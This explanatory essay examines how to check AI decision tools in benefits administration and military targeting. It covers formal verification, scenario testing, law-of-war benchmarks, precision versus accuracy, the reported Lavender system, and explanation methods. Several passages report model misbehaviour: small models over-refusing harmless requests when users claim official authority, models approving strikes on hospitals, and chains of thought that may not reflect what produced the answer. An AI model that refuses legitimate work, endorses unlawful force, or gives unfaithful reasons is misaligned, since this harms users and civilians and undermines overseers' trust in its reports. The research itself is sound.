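If the benefits software mistakes the household's one-off redundancy payment for a monthly wage and treats a notice sent to an old address as properly given, the first two entries under "Suspend today" change from "Yes" to "No". Suspension then breaks no strict rule and ranks above the letter at priority 40. The household loses its money even though the program behaved exactly as the checker proved it would.

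Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this limit. In their example, an assistant puts misleading emotional pressure on a user, but the reasoning program finds no violation if another part of the system has classified the pressure as non-manipulative. They compare this with the verification of computer chips, where a proof holds for the modelled design but does not rule out errors in the model.

A program can also encode the law incorrectly. Kwik and colleagues' minimisation test compares options by the ratio of expected deaths to military advantage, which can favour the more harmful option. A large bomb with three expected deaths and an advantage of 10 scores 0.30, while a smaller one with two expected deaths and an advantage of 6 scores 0.33, so the system selects the large bomb. A commander might defend that choice, since the law does not require precautions that would sacrifice too much military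 advantage, but the system makes it before any commander considers it. The test for choosing a target is more plainly flawed because, as printed, it selects the second target whenever the conditions for selecting the first are not met, even if the two offer very different advantages and the treaty rule does not apply.

The CalFresh example contains a similar gap. According to the hearing record, the ordinary income limit for a household of one was $1,354, but the limit was $2,082 for households with a special eligibility status. The encoded rule looks up the limit by household size alone, so it cannot distinguish between the two kinds of household. The man's income exceeded both limits, so the result was the same under either. For somebody with $1,700 a month, the solver's result would depend on which limit the researchers had entered.

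Laws also change, and the two CalFresh limits were valid for only a year. *CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that stores solved tasks and reuses the reasoning. Each stored solution records the version of the rule it depends on, and the system will not release an answer that rests only on a withdrawn version. This safeguard works only if somebody has registered the change. Keerthana and Gupta state that their proof depends on the checked encoding and does not show that anyone interpreted the original text correctly.

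A checker also cannot add an action that the planner left out. If nobody lists sending the letter as an option, the program can only choose between suspending the payments and doing nothing. The proof then guarantees only the better of two poor options, and nobody has examined whether suspension is necessary.

### Systems with no rule to inspect

A language model generates text using numerical weights, often billions, adjusted during training. Nobody can point to where it stores a rule against excessive harm. A developer can write such a rule into the model's instructions, and the model may usually follow it, but the instruction is only another input and doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Drechsler and Plump hope eventually to use their rules in training such models. They consider it unrealistic to verify a whole model's internal workings with current techniques, and suggest proving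 properties of the system around it, such as which tools the model may call.

The alternative is a scenario test. A tester describes a situation, records the recommendation and compares it with what the law allows. In difficult cases the tester has no agreed answer for the comparison. Pairs of cases offer a partial way round this. The tester changes one fact, keeps everything else the same, and looks at how the recommendation responds:

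- The building gains a nursery on the ground floor. Support for the strike should not increase.
- The enemy staff left the building yesterday and will not return. The system should withdraw its recommendation.
- The household's jump in income turns out to be a one-off payment. The case for suspension should weaken.
- The household has a different surname. Nothing should change.

The tester only needs to know whether each fact should count for or against the strike, and experts largely agree on that. Some results will still be ambiguous. If the system recommends the strike both with and without the nursery, it may have left the children out of its assessment, or it may have included them and still rated the harm acceptable. Testing a larger change, or having the system give a score instead of a yes or no, would help distinguish these two cases.

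A related experiment shows why testers should not assume that a system responds sensibly. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small language models refused harmless requests significantly more often when the requests opened with a claim that the user had official authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The added fact was not a moral one, but a caseworker who explains the official purpose of a question could run into the same problem.

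### Test scores on harm and the law of war

Researchers have proposed many tests of whether AI systems respect written ethical principles, but few of them concern harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 articles in a literature search that ran to 2023. About 90 per cent dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The remaining tenth covered seven other principles, including non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm. Most measures examined only the model or its output, and the articles gave little guidance on what score should stop an organisation from using a system.

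Tests on the law of war have since become more common. The tests that are easiest to score measure whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them against the texts. The tested models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, had average scores between 81.1 and 95.4 per cent.

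One test question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option restates the ban on excessive harm and the duty to take precautions. A model can select it without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which an officer needs to know. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system's recommendations respect proportionality, though a low score would be a good reason to reject the system.

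In another kind of test, researchers ask a model for help with something openly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. The paper cites the results as evidence that leading models can recognise and refuse overtly unlawful requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best at explaining its refusals, gave legally reasoned ones 80 per cent of the time. But an officer who asks for the best way to disable a headquarters is making a lawful request, so any violation would be in the model's answer.

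Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists for judging the answers, including one for comparing expected advantage with expected civilian harm. The compliance score is the share of applicable legal limits that the recommendations respected.

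| Type of model | Compliance with the law of war |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0 to 92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6 to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0 to 38.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but still committed a violation about one time in twelve. Disproportionate force was the most common type of violation, at 38 per cent of the total. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. When five of the models reasoned in writing before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average.

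The scores deserve some caution because the three language models that marked the answers were also among the nine being tested. Li and colleagues compared five possible markers with human experts on 27 answers. On average, the markers agreed with the experts in 88.9 per cent of cases when they used the lawyers' checklists and 71.1 per cent when they did not. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 answers contained violations, and that each marker missed between one and three of them. Li and colleagues also date the tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, only in March.

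Single questions cannot reveal whether a model's behaviour changes over the course of a crisis. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, therefore ran 90 simulations in which models directed countries through several rounds of conflict. All three models chose civilian targets in some runs, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The average simulated civilian toll of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early rounds to 27.7 in the late ones. LLaMA-3.1 chose 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct decisions, or to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The differences still show a buyer that the choice of model can affect how much civilian harm the advice would cause.

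### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 scenario tests and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is r, the probability of finding none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.1 per cent. At any higher rate the probability would be lower still, so the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

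If the system makes 6,700 recommendations in use, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, which the tests do not exclude, would produce about seven violations. The developer would need about 20,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one expected violation in 6,700. A single violation among the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, or roughly eleven in 6,700. Small test sets support only weak claims. If a model passed all 136 WARBENCH scenarios, and each counted as one test, the limit would be about 2.2 per cent, or nearly 150 violations in 6,700 recommendations.

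These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If a developer writes 30 stories and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and dates, the system may treat all the versions of a story alike. The evidence is then closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the limit is closer to 10 per cent than to 0.1. The figures also require the marker to recognise every violation. If the marker misses one in seven at random, the limit rises only slightly, to about 0.12 per cent. But if the marker never recognises a certain kind of violation, such as harm from a damaged water supply, the rate of that kind remains unknown.

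Most importantly, the limit applies only to cases like those tested. In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues scored the military quality of each recommendation from 0 to 1, in addition to assessing legal compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.52 when they removed 60 per cent of it, and 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent with contradictory reports. They describe models relying on whatever simple figures remained, such as troop numbers, instead of becoming more cautious. A system that passed 3,000 tests with complete files could therefore behave quite differently when an officer has only half the information.

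The software tested must also be the software in use. Engineers often store a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on a small device. In WARBENCH, this reduced the compliance of the small model Llama-3.2-3B from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, so users of the compressed version would have learned very little from a test report on the full model.

In related advice, Keerthana and Gupta say that developers of systems with a built-in checker should estimate error rates on independent sets of tasks, not infer them from the checker's existence. In the benefits example, that means testing how often the software mistakes a one-off payment for a wage, since a proof about the ranking program cannot show how often this happens.

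### Who can run these checks

An organisation that uses a symbolic system can examine its rules without reading the whole program, if the developer shares them. Drechsler and Plump keep the list of properties and priorities separate from the ranking program. An agency's lawyers could therefore object that "essentials" omits heating, and the developer could change the list without rebuilding the rest. Repeating the proof is harder because it requires the code and the formal specification. Most users would have to rely on the developer or someone else who has both.

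The predicates may be more useful to the caseworker than the proof. If the screen shows "leaves the household unable to buy essentials: no", a caseworker who has spoken to the family can tell if this is wrong and correct it. With only a score of 87, the caseworker would have nothing so specific to dispute. The developer has to design the screen to show these entries, but the caseworker can then check them with a telephone call and no technical skill.

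Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla have published their code and encoded rules, so a Californian agency could check a letter before sending it, and a claimant's lawyer could check it afterwards. Agencies elsewhere would first need lawyers and programmers to encode their regulations.

Users can run pairs of cases themselves if the system accepts invented inputs. A benefits agency with a test account could enter forty pairs of fictional households in an afternoon, repeating each one if the same input can get different answers. An officer using a targeting tool usually can't do this, because the tool may draw its inputs from live sensors and intelligence databases. The developer or a specialist unit would have to build a simulated feed well before an operation.

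Running thousands of tests requires automated access to the system and a reliable way of marking the answers. A large ministry could arrange both, but it would still depend on the developer to disclose whether the test cases were in the model's training data, since the model might then have memorised the answers. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised, but one of their two methods needed detailed output probabilities, which they could obtain only from open models. The developer must also disclose which version of the model is running and when it changes. An agency can repeat its forty pairs after each announced update, but a single caseworker cannot detect an unannounced one from the screen.

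## What accuracy figures show about harm

Besides scenario test results, a developer may give users an accuracy figure, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. This figure can be very high even when most of the people the system flags have done nothing wrong.

### A tool that is right 94.9 per cent of the time

Suppose the benefits agency screens 100,000 households, of which 2,000 are committing fraud. Its tool flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent households and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

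| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Several measures come out of this table, and they answer different questions:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all households that the tool classifies correctly: (1,800 + 93,100) / 100,000, or 94.9 per cent.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest households that it flags: 4,900 / 98,000, or 5 per cent.
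- The *false-negative rate* is the share of fraudulent households that it misses: 200 / 2,000, or 10 per cent.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged households that are fraudulent: 1,800 / 6,700, or 27 per cent.

The caseworker needs to know the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, because the caseworker sees only flagged households. Nearly three in four of those households are honest. The developer could still truthfully advertise 94.9 per cent accuracy, although a tool that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent.

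Precision is low because there are 49 honest households for every fraudulent one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest ones affects many households. For the same reason, users cannot assume that the tool's precision in a test will hold in use. If the developer tested the tool on 1,000 old files, half of them fraudulent, it would flag 450 fraudulent households and 25 honest ones. Precision would be 95 per cent in the test and 27 per cent in use, even though the software and its error rates were the same.

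The example also assumes that somebody knows which households are fraudulent. An agency that investigates every flagged household can calculate the precision, but it learns the false-negative rate only if it also investigates a random sample of the unflagged households.

### Choosing the threshold

The tool gives each household a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose the figures so far are for a threshold of 80, and the agency is considering two alternatives.

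| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest households flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,960 | 19,600 | 9% | 80.4% |
| 80 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 94.9% |
| 95 | 1,000 | 490 | 67% | 98.5% |

The household with a score of 87 would face suspension at a threshold of 60 or 80, but not at 95. The evidence against it is weaker than one would infer from the 27 per cent figure, which includes the households with the highest scores. Of the 5,210 households scoring between 80 and 95, 800 are fraudulent, or about 15 per cent. A caseworker should therefore ask how often the tool is right about scores near 87, rather than about all scores above the threshold.

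Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 catches 800 more frauds and flags 4,410 more honest households, about 5.5 for each extra fraud. Lowering it again to 60 catches only 160 more frauds and flags about 92 more honest households for each one. An agency that settles on 80 has in effect decided that catching one more fraud is worth 5.5 wrongful flags but not 92. Statisticians can calculate these ratios, but deciding which is acceptable requires a view on how bad it is for a family to lose its rent money. Picking the threshold with the highest accuracy also involves a judgment about harm, because accuracy gives a missed fraud and a wrongful flag the same weight.

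### What perfect accuracy would leave out

Suppose a new version flags all 2,000 fraudulent households and no others. The caseworker still cannot tell from the flag whether suspension is proportionate. One household may have hidden a full-time wage for years and another a few hours of cleaning work, but the tool puts both in the same class. The flag also doesn't show whether repayment in instalments would be enough. If payments are suspended, children in the household lose the rent money too, though they hid nothing. Somebody still has to decide whether recovering a small sum justifies the risk of an eviction.

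Similarly, in the strike case, even if the tool never mistakes an ordinary building for a command post, the officer still faces three expected deaths and still has to determine what the strike would gain.

An average error rate can also hide who is affected by the errors. Suppose 10,000 of the honest households have irregular earnings from seasonal work, and the tool flags 4,000 of them, along with 900 of the other 88,000. The overall false-positive rate is still 5 per cent, but it is 40 per cent for seasonal workers' households and about 1 per cent for the rest.

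### Errors before and after classification

An accuracy figure usually describes one step, sorting cases into classes. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the verification of a military target into several stages and argues that civilians can become targets by mistake at each one.

The first step is *legal qualification*, in which people decide which classes of person or object are lawful targets, such as the members of a certain armed group. If they wrongly include the staff of a civilian ministry, a tool could identify every employee correctly, and all of them would be civilians. No test of the software would reveal the mistake, because the testers would be using the same wrong definition.

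The next source of error is the *choice of features*. Sometimes a system can detect what makes someone a target, for example that a person is carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it must rely on a proxy feature, a measurable trait that stands in for the fact that legally matters. For example, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is a proxy for that membership. In many conventional wars it is such a good proxy that an attacker can practically ignore the exceptions. Members of armed groups who mix with civilians provide no such sign, so a system may combine many weak proxies into one score.

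Errors of *classification* occur when the software misapplies the features, for instance when a malfunction leads it to flag somebody who does not have them. Finally, the attackers can make errors of *identification and location*. Wolf cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The attackers mistook the building for a different one; they did not think that an embassy was a lawful target.

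Errors at successive stages compound. If a system classifies people correctly 90 per cent of the time, the tracking software finds the right person 90 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, about 81 strikes in 100 will reach a correctly classified target. A test of the classifier alone would show 90 per cent accuracy because it leaves out the tracking errors.

Wolf also works through the threshold problem for combined proxies. Suppose a person who shows every proxy feature has a 99 per cent chance of being a fighter, but only half of all fighters show every feature. Out of 1,000 fighters, the system would flag 500, together with about five civilians, and miss the other 500. If commanders accept a 90 per cent match instead, the system finds more fighters and also flags more civilians. (Wolf's "rate of false positives" is the share of flagged people who are civilians,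 which is what remains after subtracting precision from 100 per cent. It is not the false-positive rate of the benefits example.)

Wolf reads the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target as covering all these stages. A precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, so an army has to know its error rate before it can apply the test. Halving a 20% error rate would remove 100 mistaken targets from every 1,000 proposals, while halving a 1% rate would remove five. An army might therefore be obliged to accept a delay in the first case that it could not justify in the second.

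Civilian agencies can have the same trouble with the outcome they train a tool to predict. The benefits agency has no list of everyone who committed fraud, so it may instead use a list of households it ordered to repay money. But some honest households receive repayment orders because they cannot understand the agency's letters and never contest them. A tool trained on this list would learn to pick out such households. It might predict repayment orders extremely well, and test as accurate against the same records, while the agency kept taking money from the people least able to object.

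### Fewer errors per case and more errors in all

Harm can also increase as accuracy improves if the organisation acts more often. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the number of errors that human review misses as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the probability that an output is wrong, and d is the probability that a reviewer detects the error.

Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets a month and get 10 per cent of them wrong. If reviewers catch half the mistakes, five mistaken strikes go ahead. The army then buys software that proposes 1,000 targets a month and gets only 4 per cent wrong. If reviewers still catch half the mistakes, 20 mistaken strikes go ahead. If they have less time for each target and catch only one mistake in ten, the number rises to 36. Even with reviewers catching half, the software would need an error rate of 1 per cent to keep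 the number at five.

Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody may submit work and reviewers cannot control how much arrives. Naito's forecast that the load will eventually exceed the reviewers' capacity does not apply to targeting, because an army decides how many proposals to generate and act on. The formula still applies, and it shows that the rise in mistaken strikes results from the army's decision as much as from the software.

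Incidental harm also grows with volume, even if every target is correct. If each strike kills two civilians on average, 100 strikes kill 200 and 1,000 strikes kill 2,000. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk when a system produces targets at an unprecedented rate. Viveros Álvarez adds that a stated success rate may mislead because some systems keep learning from new data, which changes the rate.

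The argument depends on what the army would have done without the software. If it would still have attacked 1,000 targets, and analysts would have got 10 per cent of them wrong, the software reduces the number of mistaken proposals from 100 to 40. The extra strikes might also replace a ground assault that would have killed more people. A user who wants to know whether the software increases harm therefore needs the number of attacks with and without it, as well as the error rate.

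### The reported use of Lavender

The most detailed public account of an accuracy figure used in practice comes from the war in Gaza, and the Israeli military rejects much of it. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine with Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets.

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software learned the characteristics of known operatives and searched for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but describes a similar "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a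 known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, though civilians displaced by war may well do the last two.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified a likely training method from a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool is either Lavender or one built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with some people whom the military has marked as militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers cannot simply count false positives. An unlabelled person whom the tool flags may be a militant or a civilian flagged by mistake, and somebody has to investigate to find out which.

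The officers told +972 Magazine that intelligence staff did this once for a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected. About 90 per cent were found to be affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army relied on this result to give general approval for using Lavender's lists. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The 90 per cent is an estimate of precision. If it applied to all 37,000 people, the system misidentified about 3,700 of them. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number could be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The same result would look much better as a false-positive rate, because 3,700 people are less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's population. A developer could describe such a system as correctly clearing more than 99.8 per cent of civilians.

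Two other claims by the officers cast doubt on whether even the 90 per cent figure applied to later strikes. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold normally means lower precision, so the sample would no longer describe the people on the list. The definition of a target also seems to have been loose. The sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, whereas the law permits attacks on members of its armed wing and on people taking a direct part in hostilities. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers. In Wolf's terms, these are problems of legal qualification and choice of features. A sample that used the same loose definition would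 have counted some civilians as correct results.

For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only human check before approving a target was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The check could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else.

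A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The organization considers phone location too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular place, especially in a war, when people often change numbers and devices. According to the summary of the +972 Magazine investigation, bombs sometimes hit a home when the target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time whether the target was inside.

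The officers also said that the army used fixed limits on civilian deaths instead of weighing each attack. One source put the limit at 15 for each junior militant, and another put it at 20. B. said that the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders.

An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If everybody in the houses died, ten such strikes at 90 per cent precision would have killed nine militants and 101 civilians, including the man whom the system had misidentified. With perfect precision, they would have killed ten militants and 100 civilians. This would have prevented one strike with no lawful target, which matters a great deal legally, but it would hardly have changed the civilian death toll. The toll depended far more on the decision to attack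 people at home and on how many deaths commanders would accept.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that such a system chose targets. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they describe Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. They say they use no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. They also reject outright the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

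Under the procedure described in a longer IDF explanation (2024), an intelligence analyst must examine the evidence independently and may not identify a target from the database alone. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Before each attack, the procedure requires feasible precautions and an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. The IDF say that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, but neither statement gives an error rate.

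The undisputed facts are that a tool called Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about suspected militants, and that the military's rules require a person to approve each target. The main disputes are over whether Lavender scored people, how carefully anyone checked its output, and whether the army applied fixed casualty limits to whole categories of target.

On checking, the IDF describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be true if units did not follow the directives. The accounts of scoring are harder to reconcile. The IDF deny using AI to predict who is a terrorist, but the presentation that Human Rights Watch examined described software for finding new suspects. One possible explanation is that the presentation was about a tool that was no longer in use.

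The officers are anonymous, and nobody outside the military has examined the system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to it. Wolf uses the reports only as an illustration and takes no position on whether they are true. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Washington Post investigation found that senior military officers had debated the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether the systems' recommendations received enough scrutiny.

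### Comparing predicted with observed harm

None of the usual accuracy figures measures how many civilians an organisation harms. To learn that, an army would have to compare its planners' estimates with the actual deaths over many strikes. It should look for rare disasters as well as the average, because 100 strikes could average three deaths each even if 97 killed nobody and the other three killed 100 people each.

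The IDF's statement is right that commanders must judge proportionality on the information available before a strike, not in hindsight. But if strikes repeatedly kill far more people than predicted, that information is available before the next strike, and a reasonable commander could not keep relying on the same estimates.

Predicted and actual harm can be difficult to compare, as strikes in Gaza show. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in each house, so there may be no prediction to check for those strikes. For the attack on the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal in October 2023, one of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians. A resident recalled about 50 bodies and 200 wounded people on the first day, but the search of the rubble took five days, so that count was incomplete. The 300 was also a limit on acceptable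 deaths rather than a forecast, so we cannot tell from these two numbers whether anyone estimated the harm correctly.

Old data can also make predictions wrong in a consistent direction. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found files that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of one of its websites. The files divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. They seemed to relate to systems for monitoring evacuations and projecting civilian harm, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm where they came from or how the military used them. If planners relied on such figures, they would badly undercount the people in any block that had since filled with displaced families.

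Total casualty figures are easier to obtain but less informative. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the officers' account of attacks on homes, but it doesn't show which of those attacks began with a recommendation from Lavender. Linking a death to a recommendation requires records that only the military could hold.

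The benefits agency could more easily make its own comparison by following a random sample of suspended households and recording how many were entitled to the money, how long they went without it and whether they fell behind with the rent. Counting only successful appeals would miss the households that never appealed.

Such comparisons might well favour the software. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a decision-support system must flag more civilians by mistake than people working without one. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF said in a statement to the Washington Post, republished by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. A tool that combines recent images and intelligence reports could plausibly reveal a family that an overworked analyst would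 have missed.

RUSI's commentary accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that the evidence from Gaza suggests it was used more for speed than for accuracy. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Washington Post that faster targeting, combined with doubts about accuracy and an apparently higher tolerance for civilian deaths, led to a higher death toll. To show otherwise, an army could publish the number of strikes, predicted deaths and observed deaths from before and after it introduced a tool. This evidence would be imperfect because the fighting would differ between the two periods. A benefits agency could get better evidence by introducing its tool in a randomly chosen half of its offices and counting the honest households that lost their payments in each half.

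## What an explanation shows about how a recommendation was reached

Error rates describe thousands of cases. The caseworker may know that only about 15 per cent of households scoring between 80 and 95 are fraudulent, but that figure doesn't explain why the tool gave this household a score of 87. Developers therefore attach explanations to individual recommendations. An explanation may show how much each fact contributed to the score, describe a change that would have altered the result, or give reasons in ordinary language.

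### How much each fact contributed

*Feature attribution* divides a score among the facts that went into it. A common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), lenders have widely adopted SHAP to show why a credit score rose or fell.

Suppose the benefits tool uses only three facts: a jump in income, a new address and a form returned late. The explanation software runs the tool on every combination of these facts, starting from a reference household with none of them.

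| Facts present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Income jump | 60 |
| New address | 36 |
| Late form | 36 |
| Income jump and new address | 78 |
| Income jump and late form | 66 |
| New address and late form | 42 |
| All three | 87 |

The income jump adds 30 points for a household with nothing else against it, but 45 for one that also has a new address and a late form. The Shapley value averages these additions over every order in which the facts could enter the calculation:

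φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and S is any set of facts that leaves out fact i. |S| is the number of facts in that set, and v(S) is the score when only those facts are present. The sum runs over all such sets. With three facts, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other facts, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. For the income jump this gives:

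φ = ⅓(60 − 30) + ⅙(78 − 36) + ⅙(66 − 36) + ⅓(87 − 42) = 10 + 7 + 5 + 15 = 37

The same calculation gives 13 for the new address and 7 for the late form. Together with the reference score of 30, they add up to 87.

From these figures, the caseworker would know to check the income jump first, and a telephone call would reveal that it was a one-off redundancy payment. But the attribution would be the same if the money were a hidden wage, because the tool treats both alike. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish between why a system denied somebody credit and why that person is not creditworthy. Feature attribution answers only the first question, so it accurately describes the tool's calculation even if the tool is wrong about what fraud looks like.

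The figures also depend on the method's settings, such as the choice of reference household. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate the figures from a sample of them. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case can then pick out different "important" features.

### What would have changed the result

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to a different result. The software tries altered versions of the household's details until one scores below the threshold of 80. It could report that the score would have been 78 if the form had arrived on time.

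The table's other two counterfactuals give a score of 66 without the new address and 42 without the income jump. Removing any one of the three factors would have prevented the flag, including the late form, which has the smallest Shapley value. Both kinds of explanation describe the calculation correctly, but a caseworker who sees only the attribution may think the form hardly mattered, while one who sees only the first counterfactual may think the whole case depended on it.

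Somebody has to choose which counterfactual to show. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells a woman she would have got her loan with a higher income, a longer employment record and a smaller request, but leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. They also point out that a counterfactual, such as that another $200 of income would have been enough, is more useful to a rejected applicant than a list of 100 features.

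A counterfactual describes a different household rather than a different measure, so the caseworker can't learn from it whether a letter would do instead of a suspension. It can be mistaken for part of a necessity test because it mentions an alternative.

### Reasons written by a language model

Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn another system's output into prose for staff who deal with clients or check compliance. The model receives the Shapley values and might write, "The main concern is a sharp rise in income in March." In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that such summaries can leave out causes or invent them, even when the underlying figures are right.

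In other systems, the same model makes the recommendation and gives the reasons. It may write the reasons after the answer, or it may first produce a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer step by step. Developers train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought. In either case, the model generates each word from the case file, its instructions and what it has already written. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model has no separate record of how it reached its recommendation, so reasons written afterwards are unlikely to come from introspection.

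### Whether anything was weighed

Explanations of the strike recommendation would mostly be about the match score. An attribution might show that antennas on the roof contributed 0.4 of the 0.9, and a counterfactual might show that the score would have been 0.5 without them. Neither would include the three expected deaths or the value of the strike, because the matching software never compared them. A system that compared them, like the one Kwik and colleagues proposed, could report its estimates of harm and advantage and the ratio between them, and the officer could then ask who had rated the advantage at 10.

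Written reasons need more care because a language model can write that "the military advantage outweighs the risk to three civilians" even if it has received no information about the advantage. The officer should ask which report or estimate this judgement relies on. If there is none, the sentence is not evidence that anyone or anything weighed the advantage against the risk.

A model could actually be weighing the sides in its chain of thought if its answer depended on what it wrote about each one. Researchers can test this by cutting the text short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Lanham and colleagues on Claude models, in which the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A user therefore can't assume that the written comparison produced the recommendation.

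### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its readers or resembles the reasons a person would give, and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. In one example from Martens and colleagues, a lender's explanation is plausible but unfaithful because it mentions "employment stability", which the lender's model does not use. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a cancer-detection tool that highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor would find this explanation implausible, but if it is faithful, it gives the doctor a good reason to disregard the diagnosis.

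An explanation can be faithful even when the recommendation is wrong. The benefits tool's explanation faithfully showed that the income jump added 37 points to the household's score, but the household was innocent.

Users can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but their judgement depends on their expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Someone has to experiment on the system to judge whether the explanation is faithful, because it can look acceptable even when the output rests on other grounds. Even the solver that checked Californian benefits letters against the regulations could not show that a legally valid reason was the actual reason for the decision.

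### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

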